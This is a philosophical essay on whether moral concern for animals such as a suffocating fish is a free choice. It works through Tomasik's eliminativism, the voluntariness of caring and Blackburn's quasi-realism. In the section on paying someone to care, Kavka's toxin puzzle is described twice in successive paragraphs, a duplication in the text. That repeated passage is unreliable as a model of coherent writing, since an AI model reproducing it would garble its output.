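# Whether we can care about whatever we like, and how to choose the scope of moral concern

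## The argument that moral concern is a choice, and the objection it invites

Moral concern is the weight a person gives to how things go for a being for that being's own sake, and not only because of the effects on others. The scope of moral concern is the set of beings that receive it, together with how much weight each receives. Philosophers disagree about whether that scope should end with human beings, mammals, or insects, or extend beyond animals altogether. They also disagree about whether this question has an answer that we could get wrong or is ultimately ours to decide.

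A fish lies suffocating on the deck of a boat. Aversive signals are spreading throughout its brain, and its fear system is releasing stress hormones into its body. It is looking for a way out, and its synapses are changing in strength to store the memory of a terrible experience. A woman on the deck accepts all of this and does not believe that fish are mere machines, but she says, "I choose not to care." Has she made a mistake, and if so, about what?

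The description of the fish comes from Brian Tomasik's essay *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), published with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, finds that the listed processes look very bad to him, and he feels almost as much empathy as when he thinks of the fish in the ordinary way, as a creature in agony. Yet he also argues that which beings we care about is up to us, and the woman seems to be relying on that claim.

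A moral patient is a being to which others owe moral concern for its own sake. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser asks which beings are moral patients and concentrates on one common criterion, phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature. Reductionists about consciousness hold that it is just certain physical or computational processes. Eliminativists hold that we should replace the concept with descriptions of those processes. Tomasik has written as both, and he thinks the two positions differ mainly in wording. He compares them to two ways of treating *élan vital*, the supposed life force. We can say that it is the set of properties that define life, or we can drop the term as imprecise, and the biology is the same either way. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true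 independently of anyone's attitudes, and moral anti-realists deny this.

### From tables to insects

In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik begins with an ordinary four-legged table, then considers a rock on a beach. The rock does not look like a table, but people on a picnic might sit down and eat from it. Nobody thinks that a closer look at the rock would settle whether it is really a table. We already know its shape, its material and what people do with it, so we only have to decide whether to extend the word to it. "Table" covers a cluster of things that resemble one another in various respects, with clear cases in the middle and doubtful ones at the edge.

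He thinks "conscious" works the same way. Brains, computers and stones all contain physical processes, some very like those in us and some hardly like them at all. Once we have described these processes fully, there is no further fact about which of them are *really* conscious. He observes that people readily accept this for the rock but insist that there must be an objective answer for a mind.

One reply is that each of us knows what pain is from having it. Adriano Mannino told Tomasik in a discussion that he knows what he means by pain because he points inward and means *this*, without any reference to algorithms. Tomasik answers that pointing fixes a meaning only where the things in question are all alike. Someone can point at a single electron and thereby mean electrons because electrons are physically identical, but minds differ. If "this" means exactly the state that Mannino is in,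 then probably nobody else has ever been in pain. If it means states *like* his, someone has to say how similar they must be and in which respects, because pointing doesn't settle either question.

Lexicographers, scientists and philosophers of mind might each recommend where to draw the boundary of "conscious emotion". Tomasik wants the category for ethical purposes, so he stipulates that the term will mean the physical operations he cares about morally. He compares the term to "justice". How just a society is becomes a matter of fact once justice is defined, but part of the argument is about which definition to use.

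The question of whether insects suffer then has two parts. The first is whether the processes in an insect's brain are similar enough to the ones we call suffering in ourselves that we decide to care about them, which Tomasik says is fundamentally "up to us". The second is whether insects meet the criterion we choose. If we decide, for instance, that a creature must model its own reception of painful signals and not merely receive them, whether insects do that is an open factual question for biologists.

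He makes the same point more generally in another essay on Reducing Suffering, written mostly in 2013. There is a well-defined answer to which things have mass and how much, but not, in the same way, to which things can suffer and how much. We have to choose what to count, and in principle we could choose anything. In practice, he adds, most of us feel bound by regularity conditions, self-imposed requirements to give similar concern to beings that differ only trivially. He also insists that these judgements are not purely subjective, because they depend on what is going on in the creature, which we often do not know yet. He himself gives some weight even to plants and bacteria, a far wider scope of concern than that of the woman on the deck.

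Tomasik's argument depends little on his stipulation about "conscious emotion", and he says the argument would work with a different definition after small changes. The stipulation can look like a trick because, if the phrase just means "what I care about", its boundary depends on what I care about by definition. If consciousness is instead defined as, say, the broadcasting of information throughout a brain, then whether the fish is conscious is a question for neuroscientists, and the remaining choice is whether anyone should care about brain-wide broadcasting.

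### Two claims that come apart

The argument combines two separate claims. The first is that there is no sharp fact about which beings are conscious, and the second is that there is no fact, independent of our attitudes, about what is worth caring about. A person can hold either claim without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both lead to the conclusion that "it is up to us". Tomasik holds both and keeps them apart in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He writes that anti-realists already took ethics to be a projection by the person who does the valuing, and that eliminativists add that consciousness, the thing they value, is also partly a human construction, in the sense that nations and tables are.

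The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2022) reaches a similar claim about consciousness without relying on anti-realism about value. He considers type-B materialism, roughly the view that consciousness is a physical property but that we could learn this only by investigation, not by analysing the concept. He argues that if this view is right, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that our concept of phenomenal consciousness is indeterminate between a property of neurons that is distinctive of mammals and a functional property that many more animals share. Birds, fish, insects and octopuses would then have indeterminate moral status. This troubles Birch because he thinks consciousness matters. He holds that when a being consciously experiences the frustration of its interests, those interests deserve higher priority than the interests of a non-conscious being that behaves in the same way. A moral realist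 could accept the whole argument. Similarly, there might be an objective duty to keep promises even if there is no exact point at which a vague assurance becomes a promise.

Conversely, someone can be a realist about consciousness and an anti-realist about value. *Consciousness Realism* (Vinding 2016) defends a physicalist view on which consciousness is real and nobody can reasonably doubt it, since every belief we are aware of, including the doubt, appears in consciousness. An anti-realist about value can accept this, along with the further claim that a creature either feels something or does not, and that this fish does. She will still say that the fish's agony, though real, matters only if somebody cares about it. Tomasik similarly says of his own view that even if consciousness were a concrete thing in the world, we would still have to choose to care about it.

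The two claims also give us very different amounts of freedom, and the table analogy helps the woman less than it first appears to. A vague concept leaves us discretion only in borderline cases. Someone who denies that a wooden object with four legs and a dinner on it is a table has misunderstood the word. Similarly, if the fish is a clear case of suffering, the vagueness of "conscious" doesn't allow her to exclude it. She would need a borderline case, such as a snail or a bacterium. And a policy of excluding every non-human mind would exclude chimpanzees and dogs, which are clearly conscious on most people's understanding of the word. If we have unlimited freedom to care about what we like, it must come from anti-realism about value.

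A friend of Tomasik pressed him on another limit to the analogy. If pain were only whatever we choose to label "pain behaviour", two people who swapped the labels for pain and pleasure would not be disagreeing about anything, which seems absurd. Tomasik replied that the words "pain" and "pleasure" carry ethical content, so people who dispute whether something is pain behaviour are also disputing how to respond to it. He agreed that without the ethics, the dispute would be a trivial one about words. His reply seems good, but it concedes that calling something conscious matters more than calling something a table, because we may have to help something if it is conscious.

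Michael Edward Johnson (2017), in *Against Functionalism*, regards this as a serious defect. Functionalists take consciousness to be the sum of the brain's functional properties, and Johnson objects that on their view nobody can define suffering in a way that could mediate disagreements. He is right that no measurement of the fish will resolve the disagreement between Tomasik and the woman, since they already agree about the measurements. But a sharper theory may not resolve it either. If a device that detected suffering without error found it in the fish, she could accept the reading and still say that she chooses not to care.

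### The charge of arbitrariness

Tomasik presents a thought experiment about a nearly identical device in an exchange with a friend, published on Reducing Suffering. The friend objects that it seems completely arbitrary to care about some movements of particles and not others. Tomasik agrees that it is arbitrary. He says he is a machine that responds to thoughts about suffering with a desire to reduce it, and he asks what else caring could be besides a physical being responding to real things in the world.

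He then turns the question on his friend. If there were a "pain particle" that corresponded to the felt quality of suffering, why care about that? Saying that pain belongs to a different metaphysical type from physical things would not help, because one could ask the same about things of that type. If the only non-physical thing were the feeling of putting your foot into silly putty, would that be all you cared about?

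The friend also asks why Tomasik still cares after seeing that there is nothing special about these patterns. Tomasik replies that people don't enjoy ice cream any less when they learn that it is a collection of atoms in a particular arrangement. Similarly, pain doesn't hurt less once you know that it involves chemical and electrical signals in nerves.

The friend's last question is harder. If concern for pain is arbitrary, it has the same standing as everything else people happen to want, so why expect it to survive critical examination when so many other wants would not? Tomasik answers that this is simply how he is. He wants ice cream, and sleep when he is tired, but has no intrinsic interest in sorting pebbles into heaps. He says he cares far more about preventing suffering than about his other wants, though he admits he is also somewhat selfish.

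The pain particle argument works well against one kind of opponent, someone who thinks that brain processes alone are too ordinary to deserve concern but that an extra ingredient, such as a quale or a soul, would deserve it. The extra ingredient would be one more fact about the world, and we could ask "why care?" about it too. Concern for what happens in a fish's brain is therefore no more arbitrary than concern for anything else.

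Realists answer "why care?" by saying that pain gives people a reason to prevent it whether or not they want to. A contributor to *Debate*, an online exchange about whether morality is objective, bases a case for realism on such "stance-independent reasons", which are reasons to care about things that do not depend on what you actually care about. If I have a reason of this kind to prevent my own suffering, the contributor argues, then suffering seems to be bad, and it takes little more to establish moral reasons. An anti-realist will deny that anyone has reasons of this kind, but the pain particle example does not support the denial. It makes it plausible that the existence of one more kind of thing is not by itself a reason to do anything, and a realist can agree with that. The example therefore does not establish Tomasik's flat claim that all ethics is ultimately arbitrary. He is more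 tentative elsewhere on the same page, where he suspects that many philosophical debates are disputes about definitions and suggests, without being sure, that the one over moral realism may be among them.

The ice cream reply reassures people who already care that explaining their concern won't make it go away. It gives someone who never liked ice cream no reason to change her mind, and the woman on the deck is in the same position with fish. The comparison may even help her case, since taste in desserts is a standard example of something nobody can be wrong about.

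Tomasik does not claim that everybody will react as he does. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he says he is mainly describing his own experience as someone who was already heavily committed to reducing suffering. He cites evidence from Anthony Jack and colleagues of a physiological limit on engaging in social and physical reasoning at the same time. So picturing a fish as a pattern of moving ions might well reduce some people's sympathy, and he treats the overall effect as an open empirical question.

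Tomasik's view does make it harder to exclude animals from moral concern on the ground that they feel nothing. Someone who believes, with Descartes, that animals are machines without feeling can say that a dog's struggles under the knife are not conscious and so do not matter. This is less easy to say if we look at the processes themselves, because a great deal of aversive processing is going on in the dog, whatever we call it. Tomasik thinks his position is more cautious for that reason.

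But the woman never used that excuse. If asked why the fish doesn't move her when a choking child would, she can give Tomasik's own answer, that she is wired that way. He used it to explain why his concern needs no further justification, and it is hard to see why it should not do the same for her indifference.

### The exclusion objection

This is the worry behind what we can call the exclusion objection. In steps, it runs as follows.

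1. Moral concern is a free choice: no fact independent of anyone's attitudes settles which beings should receive it.
2. Where no such fact settles a question, a person can answer it however she likes and make no mistake.
3. One possible answer leaves out every non-human mind.
4. So a person can leave out every non-human mind and make no mistake.

People can use this in opposite ways. A critic of Tomasik will say that the conclusion is plainly false, so we should give up the idea that concern is a free choice. The woman on the deck will accept the idea and treat the conclusion as permission.

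She should notice how much the argument permits. None of its steps depends on species, so it works just as well with "everyone outside my family" in place of "every non-human mind". This does not refute the argument, and a thoroughgoing egoist might be content with the result. But most people who would like permission to ignore fish do not want permission to ignore their neighbours, and anyone who accepts this argument for the first must also accept it for the second.

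The second premise is the weak point because the word "can" is ambiguous. The claim that we can care about whatever we like could mean at least three things.

The claim might be about *psychological ability*, meaning that a person can start or stop caring about a fish by deciding to. Whether people can do this depends on how human minds work, not on whether there are moral facts. Tomasik says that we decide what we want to care about, which suggests that we have this ability. But he also says that he is hard-wired, which suggests the opposite, since people do not usually decide on their wiring.

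Or it might be about *freedom from irrationality*, meaning that a person could exclude the fish without contradicting herself or reasoning badly. Whether she could depends on what else she believes and cares about. Suppose the woman accepts a regularity condition and grieves when her dog is in pain. If the differences between the dog and the fish are trivial by her own standards, excluding the fish is a mistake, and her own attitudes are enough to make it one. So the second premise fails on this reading, because a person's answer to a question can conflict with her other answers even if the question has no external answer.

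The remaining possibility is *moral permission*, meaning that a person does nothing wrong if she excludes the fish. The objection has force only on this reading, because the alarming suggestion is that the woman's choice is permissible. We already know that people are able to ignore fish, since many do. Learning that someone could ignore fish consistently would not be very alarming either, since people can be consistent and still act wrongly.

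Tomasik's argument does not show that she may leave the fish out. That permission is a moral claim, just as a prohibition would be, so if no moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, neither is this one. Even if we grant everything Tomasik says, including the anti-realism that the pain particle did not establish, it follows only that no external fact makes her choice wrong or permissible.

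The absence of moral facts does not by itself give the woman permission. That inference requires a principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, and an anti-realist has no more reason to think this principle holds independently of our attitudes than to think so of any other moral principle. The inference feels natural, perhaps because many legal systems contain a similar principle, but lawmakers and judges uphold that principle and could change it. The woman may adopt the moral version as an attitude of her own, and other people may adopt the opposite one, as Tomasik does. He thinks the vivisection of the dog must be at least somewhat bad, and he can say so without retracting anything he has said about particles or tables.

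A critic may reply that this leaves only his attitude against hers, and that calling her indifference bad does not show that she got anything wrong. This is a fair challenge, but it concerns what anti-realists are entitled to mean by words like "bad" and "wrong". The critic needs a separate argument for it, because the premise that nothing outside us settles the scope of moral concern does not supply one.

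## Whether a person can decide what to care about

If Tomasik is both wired to care about suffering and free to decide what he cares about, he must be deciding in an unusual sense. The woman on the deck says that she chooses not to care about the fish, but she may never have made a choice. Perhaps she just looked at it and felt nothing. Can a person become indifferent to fish, or stop being indifferent, by deciding to? This is a separate question from whether the indifference is consistent or permissible.

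### The parallel with belief

Philosophers have mostly asked this question about belief. You can raise your hand because somebody offers you ten pounds, but you can't believe that today is Christmas Day for the same reason. Bernard Williams (1973), in *Deciding to Believe*, suggested that this inability is more than an accident of human psychology.

Williams starts from the claim that beliefs aim at truth. If I could believe at will, I could adopt a belief whether or not it was true. But if I knew I had done so, I could not treat the belief as my view of how things are, because I would know I had formed it with no regard for the truth. So I could never recognise any of my beliefs as one I had acquired at will. Yet someone who can do a thing at will must know that she can, and I could hardly know this if I could never recognise a case in which I had done it. Williams contrasts believing with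 blushing. We can't blush at will, but we can easily imagine people who do.

Jonathan Bennett replied by imagining a community called Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves to believe something because they think it would be good to believe it. A Credamite always picks a claim that he already thought had some evidence in its favour, and he forgets afterwards how he came by the belief. If somebody tells him what he did, he either rejects the evidence that he did it or loses the belief. So Credamites know that they sometimes believe at will, though none of them can ever point to a current case. Pamela Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, accepts this as a counterexample to the argument as Williams gave it. *Acquiring Beliefs at Will* also concludes that the argument fails, even if nobody can hold a belief while thinking that nothing bearing on its truth sustains it.

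Hieronymi nevertheless thinks Williams's conclusion is right. Anyone who believes the butler is guilty can fairly be asked why she thinks he did it. The butler's desire for revenge helps to answer that question, and if she finds reasons like this convincing, she thereby believes he is guilty. Hieronymi calls such reasons *constitutive*. Suppose instead that the woman's life depends on her testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and that she is a terrible liar. She has an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent. But when she finds this reason convincing, she comes to believe only that it would be good to think him innocent, and she still thinks he did it. Hieronymi calls reasons of this sort *extrinsic*. To believe at will, a person would have to believe for extrinsic reasons.

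Williams's argument doesn't transfer easily to caring. Concern for a fish doesn't obviously represent anything as being the case, and if anti-realists are right, there is no independent fact about how much the fish matters. I could know that I started caring about fish yesterday by an act of will without having to conclude that I had got something wrong. So if we can't care at will, this may be a limit that human beings happen to have, like our inability to blush at will. A moral realist who thinks that concern aims at what really matters could apply more of the argument to caring. Hieronymi's explanation looks more promising, because she extends it to intentions, which don't aim at truth.

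### Paying someone to care

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money will be in your account hours before it is time to drink. You don't have to drink the toxin, and you are free to change your mind once you have the money.

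In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are offered a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, which you would gladly put up with for the money. But you will be paid for the intention whether or not you drink, so by tomorrow afternoon you will have nothing to gain by drinking. You can see this now, so you expect to leave the vial alone, and you can't intend to drink from it while planning not to. The contract also rules out workarounds such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. Kavka concludes that intentions are "only partly volitional". They depend on reasons for acting, just as beliefs depend on evidence, and the million dollars is a reason to *intend* to drink but not to drink.

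Suppose the billionaire now offers the woman on the deck a million dollars to care about the fish at midnight. She has an excellent reason to want to care. But moral concern is concern for the fish's own sake, and the money has nothing to do with how things go for the fish. If her interest in its welfare would vanish if the payment were withdrawn, she cares about the payment rather than the fish. As in Kavka's case, the money is the wrong kind of reason because it counts in favour of having the attitude but not in favour of the attitude's object.

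This "right kind of reasons" diagnosis is disputed even for intentions. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes it as popular but lists it among the false starts. Caring also may not need reasons in the way that intending does. It would be very peculiar to intend to drink a toxin and be unable to mention anything in favour of drinking it, but it is perfectly normal for a father to love his son without being able to say what makes him more lovable than other boys. If there is no right kind of reason to care, then the billionaire's offer can't fail by being the wrong kind. I suspect it would fail anyway, because wanting to care about something is different from caring about it. But if the woman spent a year looking after fish for pay, she might become fond of them and carry on when the pay stopped.

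### What Frankfurt means by caring

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made caring central to his account of the will. On his view, you can want an ice cream for just a moment as you pass a shop, but caring has to last. To care about something is to invest yourself in it, so that you gain when it does well and lose when it does badly, and to act accordingly. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Marta Szabat, Frankfurt writes that what a person cares about is "far more germane to the character of his will" than his decisions are, since a decision may reveal only what he intends his will to be.

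What a person decides to do can conflict with what she cares about. Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and who decides to do it. When the moment arrives, she finds that she can't, though nobody is stopping her and she may still believe that adoption would be best. Frankfurt calls this *volitional necessity*. He says that the action is *unthinkable* for her, meaning that she can't will it, not that she can't imagine it. Unlike an addict who fights his craving and loses, she doesn't feel that some force has overcome her will, because the limit comes from what she cares about most, and she has no wish to be someone who could give up her child.

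Frankfurt thinks that we mostly don't choose what we love. Parents find that they love their children, and the children are precious to them because of that love. They don't usually come to love them by comparing them with other children and picking the best. He also argues that at least some of our concerns have to be beyond our choice. To choose what to care about, a person must already care about something that can guide the choice. If she could change all her cares whenever she liked, her decisions would be arbitrary, and her will would have too little content for them to be really hers.

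*Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* replies that Frankfurt relies on particular psychological claims about which kinds of freedom undermine autonomy, and argues that we can form cares of our own without such limits on our freedom. Frankfurt's argument seems to fall short of his conclusion, since it shows at most that a person can't choose all her cares at once. She might still choose any one of them in light of the others. For example, someone who cares about both his family and his pigs might decide, for his family's sake, to try to stop caring about the pigs.

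### "Not up for grabs"

The slogan "the utility function is not up for grabs", from the rationality website LessWrong, sounds like a summary of Frankfurt. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much someone wants it. An early use of the slogan, in 2008, was in reply to an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee. He had argued that people must put an upper limit on their utilities, since otherwise an endless series of bets could each look attractive and together guarantee a loss. According to the reply, someone who loves life without limit should not start loving it less to satisfy a rule of decision theory, but should reject the rule if it conflicts with what he wants.

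The LessWrong wiki's entry for the slogan, *The utility function is not up for grabs*, says more generally that rationality can't constrain what you want, except where you were mistaken about what you wanted or your wants were inconsistent. According to the wiki's revision history, Zack M. Davis, who created the entry in 2009, originally made an exception only for logically contradictory wants, and Vladimir Nesov added the exception for mistakes because people can have false beliefs about their own goals. Nesov's point seems right, and it applies to the woman on the deck, who might say that she doesn't care about fish and discover otherwise when she has to kill one.

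In 2012 a reader objected that the slogan was the wrong way round, and that your utility function *is* up for grabs because you can have your own. Nesov answered that you can't change it, because it is part of the statement of the problem. They disagreed because the slogan can mean either that nobody else may dictate your values or that you can't alter them yourself. A contributor to another online discussion took it in the first sense and concluded that a utilitarian could confine her concern to everyone of her own race, to humans less than five kilometres away, or to everything that weighs 150 pounds. This repeats the exclusion objection, but as advice. If Nesov is right, however, a person can't choose a new group to care about, because she can't change her values.

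Neither reading provides much evidence about human beings. Decision theorists hold a utility function fixed so they can work out which action serves it best. Whether a person's concern for fish will stay the same over the next ten years is a question for psychology.

### Making reasons and learning values

Ruth Chang, in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), thinks that the will has more power than this suggests. Suppose that someone is $50 short of the price of a Broadway show. You have no general reason to pay for other people's theatre tickets, but you may well have one if he is your friend or your child. Chang argues that with the kind of internal commitment typical of romantic love, the commitment itself creates the reason. Many people would say instead that a commitment works like a promise, which gives you a reason because there is already a norm that people should do what they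 promise. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, she argues similarly that some reasons are given to us and we create others by an act of will, and she uses this to explain why one person has most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach.

In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang admits that a power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious. If we do have it, the woman on the deck might commit herself to one particular fish and so acquire a reason to change its water that she doesn't have for other fish. But she could then change the water every week out of duty and feel nothing. Chang's view therefore gives us some control over our reasons, which is less than control over what we care about. It also doesn't make it easy to exclude a being from our concern, because if some reasons are given to us, a person who withdraws a commitment loses only the reasons that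 the commitment created.

Agnes Callard examines a slower way of coming to care about something. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) distinguishes self-cultivation, in which a person becomes a more coherent version of who she already was, from *aspiration*, in which she acquires new values. Someone who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music can't yet hear what is good about it, but she knows this and is trying to change it. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that such a person acts for a special kind of reason, which takes account of her incomplete grasp of the value she is pursuing.

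In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) sets out a dilemma about how a person could change her own values. If the new values follow from the old ones, she has not really changed, and if they don't, something other than her seems to have changed her. Callard thinks that she can instead work towards values that she so far only partly sees. One might doubt that this takes a special kind of reason, since people can simply want to have a value that they lack. But Callard is surely right that people do work towards new values, as when they make an effort to learn to love opera or a stepchild.

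But aspiration starts from a sense that something is missing, and the woman on the deck has no such sense about fish. If she came to suspect she was overlooking something, she could spend time around fish and learn how they behave, and she might end up caring about them. Callard's account describes how she could do this, but it doesn't give her a reason to begin.

### The farmer who wants to stop caring

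A farmer who cares about his pigs might sleep badly before each load goes to slaughter. With the farm barely making a profit, he might resolve one evening to stop caring.

The next morning, the farmer can do some of what he has in mind. He can stop naming the piglets, walk past a lame sow, and ignore the animals' comfort when he decides how many to put in a pen. He can do these things at will, much as he can raise his hand, and in all of them he acts *as if* he didn't care. If Frankfurt is right, even some actions like these may be impossible for him. He may get to the ramp of the lorry and find that he can't load the old sow he raised by hand.

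Other changes take years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* illustrates the difference between direct and indirect voluntary control with a song on an instrument you have never played. You can't play it just by choosing to, but you can choose to take lessons and practise. The farmer can likewise work at being indifferent. He can pay someone else to load the lorry and stay away from the sheds on those days. He can train himself to think about kilograms and feed costs, which might dull his sympathy, as Tomasik says picturing a fish as moving ions might. Or he can do the worst jobs himself until they stop bothering him. None of this is certain to work, and some of it might backfire, since spending more time with his pigs may make him more attached to them.

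He might also try to persuade himself that pigs feel nothing. The argument about belief applies directly here. He would sleep better if he believed it, but that is an extrinsic reason and won't convince him. He can choose to read only authors who deny that animals feel, but he still has to find them convincing.

A man who cares about pigs can't stop caring just by resolving to. An hour after he resolves to stop, he may hear a pig scream and feel sick. He may also not fully want to succeed. While he still cares about the pigs, he has some reason not to become a man who would ignore them, because they would be worse off. If his concern were a volitional necessity in Frankfurt's sense, he would probably refuse to try to end it. His willingness to try suggests that it isn't one, or at least that he is ambivalent.

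The farmer's feelings protect the pigs less than one might expect. He can stop giving their welfare any weight in his decisions tomorrow, even if he still feels terrible about it. If he does this thoroughly, the lame sow goes without a vet, just as she would if he felt nothing. His concern helps her only if it eventually weakens his resolve.

So the claim that people don't choose what they care about does little to defend Tomasik against the exclusion objection. The claim is largely true, and it constrains the farmer to some extent, because he already cares and can't simply stop. But it doesn't constrain the woman on the deck, who doesn't care about fish to begin with. If anything, it helps her, since it suggests that she can't decide to start caring any more than Tomasik can decide to stop. Her statement "I choose not to care" is probably inaccurate, but she can correct it to "I don't care"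 and go on treating the fish as before.

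## Whether anti-realism makes exclusion permissible

The woman on the deck doesn't care about the fish, and perhaps she can't help that, but she could still throw it back into the sea. Anti-realism alone doesn't make it permissible to leave the fish there. To decide whether it is permissible, she also needs a theory of what makes moral claims true, if independent facts don't.

### The simple subjectivist

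Simple subjectivism gives her most of what she wants. On this theory, a moral statement describes the speaker's own attitudes. "Kicking dogs is wrong" means "I disapprove of kicking dogs", and it is true if the speaker does disapprove. If the woman says "There is nothing wrong with leaving the fish here", she means that she doesn't disapprove of leaving it, and that is true. Since whatever isn't wrong is permissible, it is also true when she says that she may leave it.

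The simple subjectivist therefore accepts the conclusion of the exclusion objection, but for a different reason. According to the objection, we may answer however we like because no independent fact settles the question. He thinks that a fact does settle it, which is that the woman doesn't disapprove. An anti-realist who doesn't equate moral facts with facts about the speaker's feelings has no reason to agree with him.

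Even on his theory, other people don't have to agree that she may leave the fish there. If Tomasik says "Leaving the fish there is wrong", he is reporting his own disapproval, and what he says is also true. If he said "She may leave it there", he would be misreporting his feelings. A subjectivist could require Tomasik to agree with her only by letting the agent's attitudes decide instead of the speaker's, so that an act is wrong for a person only if that person disapproves of it. That view is much harder to believe, because it would mean that a torturer could make torture permissible for himself by having no qualms about it.

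Simple subjectivism has a well-known defect in any case. If I say "I'm hungry" and you say "I'm not", we haven't contradicted each other. On this theory, Tomasik and the woman don't contradict each other either when he says that leaving the fish is wrong and she says that it isn't, because each is only describing their own attitudes. Yet people who argue about fishing certainly seem to disagree about it.

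### Blackburn on kicking dogs

The philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks that anti-realists have a better option. As Nick Zangwill explains in *Quasi-quasi-realism* (1990), Blackburn criticises other philosophers for confusing two views. Subjectivists think that moral judgements are *beliefs about* attitudes, whereas Blackburn thinks that they *express* attitudes. A football supporter who boos the referee is expressing disapproval, not reporting it, so it would be odd to reply "That's true."

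The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the psychology behind Blackburn's view with Jane, who sees two youths hurting a cat and thinks their action is impermissible. She hears the cat howl and forms beliefs about its pain, and all this makes her disapprove. She then "projects" her disapproval onto the scene, so the wrongness seems to be part of it, just as the cat is.

But people say that some moral views are true and that whole societies have been mistaken, which isn't how they would talk if they were just booing. J. L. Mackie thought that this way of talking was an error, because there is no moral reality for it to describe. Blackburn (2002), in *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*, replies that the talk is fine and that philosophers go wrong when they demand a special kind of fact to back it up. In the project he calls *quasi-realism*, he starts from the idea that moralising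 is a practical activity, in which we express attitudes and put pressure on one another's plans and conduct. He then tries to explain why we can still speak of truth and error when we do this.

The hardest thing for Blackburn to explain is how morality can be independent of our attitudes. Suppose everybody came to enjoy kicking dogs and admired people who did it well. Would kicking dogs then be all right? Any anti-realist may seem committed to saying yes, because he thinks there is nothing to morality beyond what people feel.

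Blackburn denies that anti-realism makes exclusion permissible. *Quasi-Dependence* (Berker 2020) breaks his argument into steps. Blackburn takes the claim "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". He then uses his general theory of moral language to work out which state of mind a person expresses by asserting or denying this conditional. Finally, he points out that the conditional is itself a moral claim, not a neutral piece of theory about morality. Berker quotes him as writing that "talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing".

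Someone who says that kicking dogs would be fine if we all liked it is taking a tolerant attitude towards the people in that imagined case. Blackburn doesn't share this attitude. He judges those people by the moral sensibility he has now, and finds them worse than people who kick dogs and feel guilty afterwards. He objects to the dog's pain, which is just as great when everyone approves of the kicking.

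He allows that attitudes sometimes make an act wrong. In some community, giving a present in return for a present might be a serious insult. Doing so would be wrong there because people would take it badly, and it would be harmless if they felt differently. Anyone who thinks that suffocating a fish is wrong *only because* some people object to it is treating it as a similar breach of etiquette, but people's feelings don't affect how much oxygen the fish gets.

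### Explaining a standard and stating it

Blackburn says the mistake comes from confusing two questions. One is why people condemn cruelty to dogs, and a full answer would include sympathy, upbringing and evolution. The other is what makes cruelty to dogs wrong, and the answer to that involves the dogs. Phrases such as "morality is based on our feelings" make the questions easy to confuse, because they could refer to why we hold a moral standard or to the content of the standard.

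Samuel Kerstein objected that, on Blackburn's account, a person with no sympathy for a minority would have no obligation not to abuse it. Blackburn found this shocking and replied with the example of parents, who have obligations because their children depend on them. If we lacked certain feelings about parents and children, we wouldn't condemn parents who neglect their children, and we might well neglect our own. It doesn't follow that a father who lacks those feelings has no obligation to his son, just as people still owe money when they stop caring about their debts.

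The same goes for the woman on the deck. Tomasik condemns what she does only because he feels sympathy for fish, and if he had grown up differently he might not condemn it. But the standard he applies to her concerns what is happening to the fish, and it applies even to people who are indifferent.

Berker thinks the first step of Blackburn's argument is flawed. Suppose utilitarians are right and an act is required because it maximises happiness. Then if the act weren't required, it wouldn't maximise happiness. But it doesn't maximise happiness *because* it is required. So "p because q" doesn't mean the same as "if q were false, p would be false". Berker concludes that quasi-realists haven't yet explained what it means to say that something makes an act wrong. That is awkward for Blackburn's answer to the excluder, since he wants to say that the dog's pain makes kicking it wrong.

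Berker suggests that quasi-realists can fill the gap with another use of "because", which introduces the basis of someone's attitude, as in "She dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar". On this kind of account, a person who says that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them expresses disapproval based on her belief that kicking hurts them. This would give Blackburn the result he wants, since hardly anyone disapproves of kicking dogs *on the ground that* they disapprove of it, though Berker also raises a problem for the proposal.

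### Whether this answers the excluder

The woman may feel that Blackburn has dodged her question. She can agree that, from within his moral outlook, kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone liked it, but still think that his theory, viewed from outside that outlook, implies that wrongness comes from us. According to Berker, the standard objection to Blackburn is that he has overlooked this external reading of the claim that morality depends on our attitudes.

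A. W. Moore challenges the same point in *Quasi‐realism and Relativism*. He worries that quasi-realism might legitimise the different ethics of groups in actual conflict. But he thinks it would be hollow to say that an ethic "reflects" people's attitudes if a difference in those attitudes could never bring a different ethic with it.

Blackburn has a good answer to the worry about legitimacy. People with different attitudes would hold different moral views, but this doesn't make their views right. Someone who says that a community of anglers is *right* to ignore the suffering of fish is making a moral judgement of her own, and we can ask her to defend it. The claim that people's moral views reflect their attitudes still seems informative rather than hollow, because it explains why they hold those views and why moral argument so often fails to change them.

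But people on both sides can talk the way Blackburn does. One of his critics, Sharon Street, imagines two people, Ann and Ben, who have different moral standards but agree that there are independent moral truths. In Blackburn's reply, Ben is soft-hearted and thinks it would be wrong to kick dogs even if everyone thought it was right. Ann comes from a less sentimental culture and thinks it would be fine even if everyone thought it was wrong. Ann isn't a subjectivist, since she doesn't think her feelings make kicking permissible. The woman on the deck could likewise say that fish don't matter, and that they wouldn't matter even if she cried over them.

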